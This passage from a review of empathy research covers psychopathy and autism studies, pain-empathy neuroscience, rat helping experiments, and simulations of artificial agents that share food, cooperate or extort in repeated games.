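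Antisocial groups showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that many people who harm others share feelings about as much as other people do. The callous side of psychopathy had the strongest negative correlation with shared feeling, between −0.34 and −0.46. Its correlation with cognitive empathy was weaker, at about −0.27.

Many of these results come from questionnaires, which people with psychopathy may answer inaccurately. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) therefore covers only tests of ability. Across 42 studies with 7,463 participants, people with more psychopathic traits did worse on theory of mind tests about both thoughts and emotions.

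Results from individual studies differ, though. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners' psychopathy scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their ability to name emotions from photographs of people's eyes. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy much lower (a correlation of −0.55) but did no worse on a test of it (−0.04). Their affective empathy was lower on both measures.

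Some tests may also be too easy to reveal a problem. Chang and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults with psychopathy could tell from a cartoon that one character loved an object, but had trouble telling that the character loved the same object as someone else. In another experiment, callous adolescents did worse than others at a task closer to real life, judging what the characters felt in a 15-minute film of a dinner party.

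Manipulative people in general are not unusually good at reading others either. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies, some of which measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and calculating approach to other people. Machiavellianism correlated at −0.29 with affective empathy and −0.09 with cognitive empathy. Manipulators may succeed mostly because they are willing to do things others wouldn't.

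### Able to empathise, but not inclined to

The neuroscientist Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested whether people with psychopathy lack the ability to share feelings or just don't use it. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes how guards brought 18 offenders with psychopathy from secure institutions to a brain scanner in Groningen. The offenders and a control group watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers then showed the films again and told participants to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find the brain regions that respond to the real experience.

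When the offenders simply watched, they showed less activity than the control group in brain regions involved in their own actions, sensations and emotions. When they tried to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert's colleague Valeria Gazzola concluded that people with psychopathy may still be able to empathise but tend to do so less.

The experiment measured brain activity, not feelings, so the offenders may have imagined the touch without sharing any emotion. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) found a different result in a larger group. The researchers scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 with high psychopathy scores, while they imagined themselves or someone else in pain. In the high scorers, imagining their own pain activated the usual regions, including the insula and amygdala, but imagining another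 person's pain did not. So telling people with psychopathy to empathise doesn't reliably produce the usual response.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* adds that activity in these prisoners' ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, increased when they imagined others in pain. The ventral striatum responds to other things besides pleasure, so this increase doesn't show that they enjoyed the thought. The same review describes another study in which people with psychopathy had more activity than others in the anterior insula when they saw someone in pain, so more activity in that region doesn't have to mean more concern.

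Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap between ability and habit in cognitive empathy. They gave 106 male prisoners a task in which an avatar stands in a room with dots on its walls. The prisoner could see all the dots, but the avatar couldn't see the ones behind it. On some trials, the prisoner reported how many dots the avatar could see, and on others how many he could see himself.

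Drayton and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy can take someone else's perspective on purpose but don't do so automatically. When asked about an avatar's view, prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as other prisoners. When asked about their own view, most people are slower if the avatar sees a different number, but these prisoners were much less affected. The least affected prisoners also tended to have more assault charges, according to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic*.

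This conclusion depends on whether the task measures perspective-taking. An arrow can slow people down as much as an avatar does, so the prisoners may have been better at ignoring a distraction. Chang and colleagues note that people with psychopathy often have trouble attending to several streams of information at once. That trouble would produce the same result even without a specific difference in how they process other minds.

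If Meffert's and Drayton's conclusions are right, a person with psychopathy often fails to notice what others think and feel, but can work it out when he has a reason to. A con artist has a reason to attend to his victim's hopes, while a robber may have no reason to think about his victim's fear. This would explain how the same person can be both cunning and oblivious. His callousness may then come partly from inattention. But inattention can't explain the con artist's callousness, because he thinks carefully about what his victim feels and still defrauds him.

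Chang and colleagues also describe two studies that followed children as they grew up. In one, theory of mind at four and a half did not predict callousness at ten. In the other, toddlers who responded to others' distress with anger or hostility were more likely to have psychopathic traits at 23. Few such studies exist, but these two suggest that callousness starts with how a child reacts to distress rather than with a failure to understand it.

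### Autism

Autistic people and people with psychopathic tendencies have different difficulties, though people often say that both lack empathy. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 who had psychopathic tendencies, autism, other behaviour problems, or none of these (the comparison group). The boys with psychopathic tendencies understood others' perspectives about as well as the comparison group, but said they felt less for victims of aggression. The autistic boys had trouble with perspective-taking, but said they felt as much for victims as the comparison group did.

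In *Dissecting empathy*, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues found the same contrast among 110 adults without a diagnosis. According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, people with more psychopathic traits shared others' emotions less but were no worse at taking their perspective. People with more autistic traits were worse at taking others' perspective but shared their emotions just as much.

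Concern therefore doesn't seem to require great skill at reading minds. The two aren't fully separate, though, because people with psychopathy also have some trouble with theory of mind. The evidence on the boys' concern is also limited to what they reported themselves. Autistic people may also respond differently to some emotions. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* describes a brain-imaging study of 19 offenders with psychopathy, 20 autistic men and 19 other men. The offenders' brain areas for movement and touch responded less than usual to almost every emotional expression, while the autistic men's responded less only to laughter and disgusted faces.

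Some of the empathy problems attributed to autism may come from alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. About half of autistic people have it, compared with about 5% of other people. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful shocks. The response in the anterior insula was weaker in people with more alexithymia, and autism made no further difference. An autistic person who can identify their own feelings may therefore share other people's feelings as readily as anyone else.

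Alexithymia also matters outside autism. In Lockwood's study, it affected how much people shared others' emotions, independently of their psychopathic traits. At least Goldman's version of simulation theory would predict this, because someone who simulates a feeling but can't tell what it is will have trouble attributing it to anyone. But theory-theory could explain the result just as well, because people with alexithymia might also have learned less about emotions in general.

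The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand someone unlike themselves. He called this mutual failure the "double empathy problem" and criticized researchers for describing only the autistic person as having a deficit.

Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) provided some evidence for this. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles so that one seemed to be, for example, mocking or coaxing the other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising these mental states when an autistic person had made the animation. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues passed a story along chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. But when they repeated this with 311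 people, they found no difference between the three kinds of chain.

Milton's argument is strongest as a warning about how researchers measure understanding. A test usually counts an answer as correct if it matches what most non-autistic people would say, so it partly measures how much someone resembles them. The argument is less successful as a complete explanation, because many autistic children find the Sally and Anne test difficult even though its correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's social style.

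### Does sharing pain use the brain's own pain system?

Smith thought we understand another's pain by feeling a weaker version of it. If so, seeing someone in pain should produce some of the same brain activity as being in pain, and the mirror neuron research suggested it might.

In a study of 16 couples, the neuroscientist Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned each woman's brain while her partner sat beside the scanner. Both had an electrode on one hand, and coloured signals showed who was about to get a shock and whether it would be painful. Parts of the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex responded whether the woman or her partner was about to get a painful shock. Areas that register where and how strongly something hurts responded only to her own pain. Women who described themselves as more empathic had stronger responses to their partner's pain. Singer and colleagues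 concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the physical sensation.

But two experiences can activate the same area without involving the same neurons. Each point in a brain scan averages over a huge number of neurons, and the anterior insula responds to many important events that don't hurt.

Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016) looked instead at patterns of activity across the whole brain. Participants felt heat on their skin and saw photographs of people's hands and feet being injured. The researchers trained one program to estimate from brain activity how much pain a participant felt, and another to estimate how much pain the participant observed. Each could tell high pain from low pain with 100% accuracy in people it had not been trained on, but neither did better than chance at judging the other kind of pain. The program for observed pain relied more on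 activity in areas that people use to think about others' minds.

This is strong evidence that seeing pain isn't just a weak version of having it, but it doesn't rule out some overlap. A program trained to find whatever best identifies felt pain will mostly detect the physical sensation, which is the part Singer thought people don't share. Photographs of strangers' injuries may also produce little shared feeling. Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2016) did find patterns in parts of the anterior insula and cingulate cortex that were common to people's own and others' pain, disgust and unfair treatment, so any shared signal may indicate only that something is bad.

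### Painkillers and empathy

Brain scans can show that two experiences overlap, but not that one depends on the other. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) tested whether empathy for pain depends on the experience of pain by reducing people's own pain. Some of the 102 participants took a placebo that they believed was a strong painkiller. Placebos can reduce pain, partly by causing the brain to release its own opioids. The people who took the placebo felt less pain from electric shocks and reported less empathy when someone else received the shocks. Their anterior insula and midcingulate cortex responded less in both cases.

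The researchers then gave a placebo painkiller to 50 more people, half of whom also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. Naltrexone stopped the placebo from reducing people's own pain, and their empathy returned to normal too. The participants couldn't have produced this result to please the researchers, because they didn't know who had taken naltrexone.

Empathy for pain therefore seems to depend on some of the same brain chemistry as pain itself. In a later experiment, however, Rütgen and colleagues found that a placebo painkiller also reduced people's response to unpleasant touch, whether they or someone else was touched, and that naltrexone didn't prevent this. So part of the placebo's effect may be a general dulling of unpleasant feelings.

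Helene Hartmann and colleagues asked whether such dulling also makes people less helpful. They gave 45 people a placebo painkiller and compared them with 45 who didn't receive it. Participants could squeeze a handle to reduce the number of painful shocks another person would receive. Those given the placebo squeezed less hard, and chose to help less often when their help would spare the person only a little pain. People who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped more. This links shared feeling to helping, but doesn't show whether people helped out of concern or to relieve their own discomfort. The two groups also didn't differ in reported empathy this time, so the evidence that the placebo reduced helping is stronger than the evidence that it did so by dulling empathy.

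Sharing pain also depends on who is suffering. In 2006, Singer and colleagues had people play an economic game with actors who played either fairly or unfairly, then scanned the participants' brains while the actors received shocks. Both men and women responded to a fair player's pain. The men responded much less to an unfair player's pain, although they knew just as well that the shock hurt. Brain areas involved in reward also became more active in the men when an unfair player was in pain, especially in those who wanted revenge. Ordinary people can therefore recognise another person's pain without caring, or even enjoy it. Byrnes would expect this of anyone who sees an enemy suffer.

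### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. If we could understand others' pain only by reproducing our own, these people would have no idea what pain is like for anyone else.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested 12 people who can't feel pain. Their ratings of painful events described in words were similar to other people's, and they judged the pain on people's faces about as well. But when they watched films of injuries that didn't show the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more. Those who were more empathic in general rated the pain in the films higher, a pattern not found among people who could feel pain.

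In 2009, Danziger and colleagues scanned people born unable to feel pain and found that their anterior insula and part of their cingulate cortex responded normally when they saw others in pain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that activity in these regions is a copy of one's own pain, since these people have never felt any.

But they have felt fear, sadness and disappointment, so they can recognise suffering in a face and share how bad it feels. They have more trouble judging how much an injury hurts when they see it happen but can't see or hear the victim's reaction. This fits fairly well with Singer's distinction between unpleasantness and sensation. Having felt pain seems to help with such judgements, but people can apparently feel concern for someone in pain without ever having felt it.

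### Rats that free their companions

Caring is harder to detect in animals, because nobody can ask them about it. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena where its cage-mate was trapped in a narrow plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by nudging its door, but nobody taught it how. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it. When the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 did. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats usually opened both, and the cage-mate got some of the chocolate.

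The free rats may have wanted company more than they wanted to help. Bartal and colleagues had found that rats kept opening the door even when it let the cage-mate out into a separate arena. But these rats had already learned to open the door when doing so led to contact, so they may have been acting out of habit. When Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) prevented contact from the start, their rats didn't learn to free the trapped one.

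Later experiments make it less likely that rats free each other just for company. Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015) put one rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike, next to a dry compartment. Its cage-mate learned to open a door to let it out, but rarely opened the door when the pool was dry. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster. Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel (2020) found that rats would release a companion from water even when they couldn't interact with it afterwards.

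Rats also seem to help trapped cage-mates partly because of emotional contagion, in which one animal's distress upsets another. In 2016, Bartal and colleagues gave midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, to rats that could free a trapped cage-mate. These rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly left their cage-mates trapped, which suggests that a rat has to be somewhat upset itself before it helps.

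Learning affects which rats other rats help. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. An inherited preference for relatives can't explain this unless rats learn which rats to treat as relatives.

Rescue alone isn't evidence of feeling. In 2009, Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Their nestmates dug away the sand and bit at the thread, but ignored trapped ants from other colonies. Few researchers think these ants empathise. A chemical signal from the trapped ant might be enough to set off digging. The rats took days to learn an unfamiliar action, so a fixed response is a less plausible explanation of their behaviour.

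### Rats that avoid causing harm

Rats will also change their behaviour to avoid hurting a neighbour. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that delivered the same amount of food. Once each rat had a favourite, the researchers set that lever to shock the rat next door as well as deliver food. On average, rats then used it less, whether or not they knew the neighbour, although some individuals hardly changed.

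Rats still used the harmful lever less when it delivered two pellets and the harmless lever delivered one, but not when it delivered three. If rats simply weigh food against harm, they value sparing a neighbour a shock more than one extra pellet but less than two. When the researchers temporarily switched off the anterior cingulate cortex, which seems necessary for rats to catch another's distress, the rats avoided the harmful lever less.

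Rats that had experienced shocks avoided the lever more than rats that had not. They may have shared their neighbour's pain more strongly because they had felt it too. Or they may have learned that squeals and jumps mean danger, and avoided the lever to protect themselves.

Batson distinguishes concern from personal distress by offering an easy escape. Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues (2019) did this with rats by letting a free rat get away from a cage-mate trapped in a tube and go into a dark compartment, since rats prefer the dark. All but one of the rats with an escape still learned to open the tube, though they took longer than rats without one. Exploration by both rats made the free rat open the door sooner, but the trapped rat's struggling did not. A rat's wish to end its own distress therefore can't fully explain why it helps, though curiosity or a liking for company might explain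 some of the rest.

In these experiments, a rat only has to notice that its companion is in trouble and learn which action ends it. It doesn't have to work out what the companion believes. If rats have some concern for each other, then concern can exist with very little theory of mind. But it would be limited to trouble that a rat can see, hear or smell. To stop a companion from walking calmly into a trap, a rat would have to realise that the companion doesn't know the trap is there.

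## Do artificial agents that model each other come to help each other?

Several groups have used artificial agents to test whether predicting a partner is enough to produce help, or whether researchers must add concern for the partner separately. Researchers can only infer why a rat frees its cage-mate, but they know what an artificial agent gains from helping because they wrote its reward function. They can also change one part of the agent, train it again and see whether it still helps.

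### Sharing food

In Yoshida and Man's model of the capuchins, one agent either eats its food or passes it to its partner. The partner can't act, so it can never repay a gift. At each step, a well-fed animal that gets no food has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry one stays hungry until it gets food. Yoshida and Man trained the agent under four conditions.

| Condition | Agent sees partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to agent's own | What the agent learns |
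|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective | No | Yes | Shares often, without knowing when the partner is hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Shares, especially when the partner is hungry |

In the affective and full conditions, the agent tries to reduce

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

A hungry agent's drive is about 2.94 higher than a well-fed one's. If a well-fed agent passes food to a hungry partner, the partner's drive falls by 2.94, and the agent counts half of that, 1.47, as its own gain. Passing the food also gives the agent a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Over a single step, it therefore gains 1.18 by sharing. Without the added term for its partner's drive, it would lose 0.29 by sharing, however clearly it could see that its partner was hungry. If both are hungry, the agent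 gains 2.94 by eating and only 1.47 by passing the food, so it feeds itself first.

Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent a list of five numbers that depends on its energy and serves as a facial expression. The agent could observe its own energy and its own expression, so it could learn a decoder that infers energy from expression. It then applied this decoder to its partner's expression. This is a form of simulation, and it works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between energy and expression. The agent would misjudge the energy of a partner with a different link, such as one that smiled when hungry.

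Yoshida and Man tested the decoder in a row of five squares, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. The agent had to fetch food and carry it to the partner. Both lost energy at every step, and the run ended if either one's energy strayed too far from its ideal level. The table shows how many steps the pair lasted on average. A range covers two versions of the test, one in which the agent saw the partner's raw expression and one in which it saw the decoded energy.

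| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Knowledge and coupling | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that started at its ideal level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the agents with only knowledge seem to have let their partners starve. Training the decoder clearly helped the agents with both knowledge and coupling. For those with only coupling, the results varied too much from run to run to tell whether training helped. Yoshida and Man had not expected an untrained decoder to help. It may have helped because even a random decoder's output changes with the partner's energy, and an agent can learn to act on that.

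In a third environment, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A selfish agent might have had a reason to keep its partner alive, since it could later need the partner to rescue it. The agents with only knowledge still didn't learn to help, but this may just be because accidents were rare (a 0.05% chance per step), which made helping hard to learn.

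Yoshida and Man built in the concern themselves by adding the partner's drive to the agent's. It is also not surprising that knowledge alone didn't lead to sharing in the first two environments, because a selfish agent has little reason to share with a partner that can't repay or retaliate. The only possible reason is that a run ended when the partner fared too badly, so sharing could have helped an agent that benefited from longer runs.

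Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed that complication by using a smaller model in which the agent's run continues even if its partner dies. Sanyal wrote the agent's decision rules by hand instead of training them, so every choice can be traced. Again, the agent fetched food for its partner only when the partner's distress fed into its own. It stopped helping when Sanyal cut this connection or gave it a false reading of the partner's energy. Helping made the agent worse off. In the one-step version, it ended with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, while its partner ended with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

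But coupling didn't guarantee a rescue. When Sanyal made both agents burn energy faster, the agent never helped, at any coupling strength Sanyal tried. Sanyal also points out that without coupling, information about the partner can't affect the agent's choices. Knowledge alone therefore failed because of how Sanyal built the agent, and the result doesn't show that knowledge could never lead to help in a more complex one.

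### Prediction and concern in a repeated dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test of prediction because the partner can respond, which gives a selfish agent a reason to care what the partner will do. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), agents play it 100 times in a row. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

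Active inference is a theory in which agents act to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this model, that mostly comes down to choosing the action with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 considers only its partner. A separate part of the agent predicts what the partner will do. It can do this with a simple fixed model, or it can learn about the partner as they play, including how much the partner seems to care about others.

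A short calculation explains most of the results. Suppose the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p. By cooperating instead of defecting, it loses 1 + p on average, while its partner gains 4 − p. Cooperating is therefore better by

λ(4 − p) − (1 − λ)(1 + p) = 5λ − 1 − p

If λ is 0, this is negative for every p, so the agent should defect whatever it predicts. If λ is 0.6, it is positive for every p, so the agent should cooperate. A better prediction can change the decision only if λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

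The simulations gave much the same results, though these were less sharp because the agents choose with some randomness. The table shows how often both players cooperated when they had the same λ.

| λ | Fixed model of partner | Learned model of partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Pairs of selfish agents almost never cooperated, whether or not they learned about each other. In pairs with λ = 0.6 and the same ability to learn, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

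The same concern made an agent easy to exploit. When paired with a selfish agent, the agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating while its partner kept defecting, and it earned about 5 less per round. Against a partner programmed always to defect, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated. It could not withdraw its concern because Albarracin and colleagues fix λ in advance. They acknowledge that the model can show the effects of concern but cannot explain how it arises.

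They also tried agents that valued their partner's losses. These spiteful agents defected in 100% of rounds and merely selfish ones in 99.9%, so an observer could hardly tell the two apart in this game.

An important limit of the comparison between selfish and caring agents is that they considered only the current round. Albarracin and colleagues also tested agents that looked further ahead. One with λ = 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. The agent cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round, and in 95% when it also considered the next one. Its average payoff rose from 2.4 to 2.9. When a similar agent played against a partner that responded only weakly to its choices, looking ahead slightly reduced cooperation.

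Even a selfish agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat if it foresees that its partner will copy its moves, like the watcher in the repeated food-sharing game. Looking one round ahead is enough, because cooperating now and defecting in the next round brings 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both brings 5 + 1 = 6. The same reasoning applies in the next round, so the agent keeps putting off the defection. The finding that prediction without concern doesn't produce cooperation is therefore about short-sighted agents, at least when the partner reciprocates.

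### Caring about one's own kind

Unlike Albarracin and colleagues' agents, people usually care less about someone who keeps exploiting them. In Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, an agent's concern depends on what it believes about its partner. They call this agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. With one partner, its utility is

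own payoff + (belief that the partner is also a Reciprocator) × partner's payoff

where the belief is a probability. The definition is circular, because a Reciprocator is an agent that cares about other Reciprocators. If it is certain that its partner is one, it values the partner's payoff as much as its own. If it is certain that its partner isn't, it doesn't value the partner's payoff at all.

Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator and can give up 1 unit of payoff to give Alice 3. He gains 3p − 1 by giving, where p is the probability he assigns to Alice being a Reciprocator too, so he gives if p is more than one third. He starts with a 50% chance that she is a Reciprocator, a 25% chance that she is selfish, and a 25% chance that she is an altruist who values everyone's payoff as much as her own.

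Now suppose Alice has the first turn and keeps her money. An altruist would have given, and so would a Reciprocator, who would start with a 50% belief that Bob is also a Reciprocator. If players do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time, the chance of seeing her keep is 0.1 for a Reciprocator, 0.1 for an altruist and 0.9 for a selfish player. Bob multiplies each of these by his initial belief that Alice is that type, which gives 0.05, 0.025 and 0.225, and divides by their sum, 0.3. He now thinks there is a 17% chance that Alice is a Reciprocator and a 75% chance that she is selfish. Giving would be worth 3 × 0.17 − 1 = −0.5 to him, so he keeps his money too.

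The same action can mean something else if Bob has already kept his own money, perhaps by mistake. A Reciprocator would then suspect that he is selfish and would keep her own money in return.

| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish | Does Bob give next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Keeps on the first turn | 17% | 8% | 75% | No |
| Gives on the first turn | 64% | 32% | 4% | Yes |
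| Keeps after Bob has kept | 64% | 4% | 32% | Yes |
| Gives after Bob has kept | 17% | 75% | 8% | No |

To distinguish justified retaliation from selfishness, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him. This reasoning could go on forever, because her beliefs depend on what she thinks he believes about her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by keeping a single record of what both players have seen. Bob assumes that Alice draws the same conclusions from it as any outside observer would.

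The last row of the table shows how limited the Reciprocator's concern is. Alice responds to harm with help, and Bob concludes that she is probably an altruist, so he stops caring about her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it recognises as its own kind.

Reciprocators, altruists and selfish players then competed in simulated populations of 10. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring replaced others. The computer drew the costs, benefits and options at random for each decision, so no two decisions were alike. Selfish players did best if each pair met only once or twice, but Reciprocators became the most common type if pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings per pair, Reciprocators stayed ahead as long as players made mistakes less than about 30% of the time.

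Reciprocators also did well when no pair ever met twice, if enough other players could watch each encounter. They were more sensitive to errors in what they saw. Selfish players took over if observers misperceived at least 7.5% of actions, because Reciprocators then formed conflicting opinions without knowing it.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Reciprocators usually beat tit-for-tat and other simple strategies, and could sustain cooperation at two to three times the error rate those strategies could. One reason is that they can judge a lapse by its context. Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, has become 95% sure that Alice is a Reciprocator rather than selfish. If she fails to give when he expects her to, his confidence falls only to 68%, and he keeps giving. The same lapse on the first turn would have ended his cooperation.

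Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the benefits of cooperation may have driven the evolution of theory of mind. Their simulations support this, because a Reciprocator that couldn't work out its partner's motives wouldn't know whom to help. But they built regard for others into the Reciprocator, and selection favoured the Reciprocator over the alternatives they provided. Their selfish players consider only the payoffs of the current decision, so the Reciprocators never had to compete in these varied games with a selfish player who gives now to receive later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without becoming one, but a far-sighted selfish player could probably imitate it quite well as long as the partnership was worth keeping.

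### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize only their own payoffs, and the agents learned to cooperate. The agents also played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

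Each agent is a neural network with a memory of the whole game so far. During training, it played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple partners with fixed strategies. Each simple partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent's input didn't identify which kind of partner it faced, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

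To find out why this training led to cooperation, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in steps. They first trained an agent only against the simple partners. It learned to identify a partner's habits during the game and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, in which a network adapts to what it has just observed without changing the strengths of its connections.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. An agent that adapts to whatever its partner does will adapt to a bad deal if every alternative is worse. Suppose the extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its victim cooperates, and never after its victim defects. A victim that always cooperates gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 per round, while the extorter gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. A victim that always defects gets nothing, so the victim does best by cooperating,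 although the extorter takes most of the gains.

Finally, Weis and colleagues had two extorters play each other. Each tried to push the other into cooperating more, and each partly gave way, so both cooperated more as the game went on. Further training strengthened this tendency until they mostly cooperated. Agents trained against the full mixture of partners from the start faced all these pressures at once, and they also ended up cooperating.

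Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead:

- Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game who their partner was, including the exact habits of the simple partners. The agents no longer had to work anything out during the game.
- They removed the simple partners, so that agents met only other learners and had little reason to become good at identifying different kinds of partner.

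Both results suggest that the agents cooperated because they had to infer what their partner was like. An agent that already knows it faces another learner can settle on defection before the game begins, and its partner then cannot influence it. More information about the partner therefore made cooperation less likely.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One trains a practical version of the embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe, which predict their own actions along with everything else. The other is ordinary reinforcement learning. Cooperation emerged with both, so it didn't depend on that theory, but it was less stable with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the experiment with two extorters, some pairs started to cooperate and then went back to defecting.

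The agents have no concern for each other. When they identified a simple partner that didn't respond like tit-for-tat, they mostly defected against it. A partner that always cooperates gives such an agent no reason to cooperate in return. Albarracin and colleagues' caring agent would treat that partner well, but a Reciprocator would eventually identify it as an altruist and stop helping it.

### Judging others' rewards by one's own

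The agents in the prisoner's dilemma know what their partner stands to gain. Outside such games, an agent would have to estimate this, and several researchers have built agents that do so from their own rewards. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, simulated a robot that shares a room with a cat. Either can harm the other in a collision. The robot imagines swapping places with the cat and uses its own experience to estimate how good that position would be. It then chooses actions by

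selfishness × value of its own position + (1 − selfishness) × value of the cat's position

A completely selfish robot often harmed the cat, and doing so also removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots took longer to learn to survive, but they eventually managed it without harming the cat.

Bussmann and colleagues distinguish the robot's estimate of the cat's situation, which they call "empathy", from how much that estimate affects its behaviour, which they call "ethics". The robot's reward spreads to the cat much as Millidge expects a learned reward to spread to others. Byrnes objects that a learner would discover that the cat's pain doesn't hurt the learner. This robot can't discover that, because the designers add the cat's value again every time the robot learns.

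The robot also assumes that the cat shares its values. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues relax this assumption in *EMOTE*. Suppose the learner collects red pellets and another agent collects green ones. The learner watches the other agent and looks for a small change to the scene that would make the same behaviour sensible for itself, such as turning the green pellets red. It can then use its own values to estimate how much the other agent wants the green pellets.

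Senadeera and colleagues added these estimates to the learner's reward and tested the learner in a game where it could press a button to let the other agent out from behind a door. Two versions of the learner opened the door in 99% and 83% of games, compared with 44% for a selfish agent. The method works less well if the agents' goals have little in common, as when one collects objects and the other explores. The estimates alone also wouldn't make the learner considerate. In two of the games, the learner could earn a reward by harming an opponent, and only the weight the researchers put on the opponent's estimated rewards discouraged this.

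In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) study an earlier step, which is how an agent recognises that something else is an agent. They trained one agent to collect food and then used it as a starting point for interpreting a new scene, in which another agent headed for the edge of a grid while a decoy wandered at random. The system tried to explain the movements of each as the choices of an agent similar to itself. This worked for the real agent but not for the decoy, and the system learned to imitate the real agent, performing almost as well as the original.

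Despite the task's name, Kuhn and colleagues describe it as "purely epistemic", meaning it concerns only knowledge. They suggest that a system could also combine its own goals with those it infers in others, and would then have a propensity to care, but they leave that step for later work. Someone would have to decide how much the other's goals should count, as Bussmann and colleagues did with their selfishness setting.

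### How to tell concern from cooperation

An agent can help because it benefits, because it happens to be passing, or because the other's condition matters to it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of accidental help. Its test environment is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent rewarded only for quickly reaching its destination rescued the trapped person in 99% of games when the vat stood on its shortest path, but in less than 4% when the rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues also built an agent that could learn from its own experience what being trapped is like, and they rewarded it for improving the trapped person's situation. It rescued the person in over 99% of games in both cases.

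A test for concern should therefore require the agent to give something up to help and get nothing back. One could pair the agent with a partner that needs food, can never return the favor and will never meet it again. Nobody else watches, and the agent's own run continues whether or not the partner survives. A selfish agent that understands these conditions has no reason to help.

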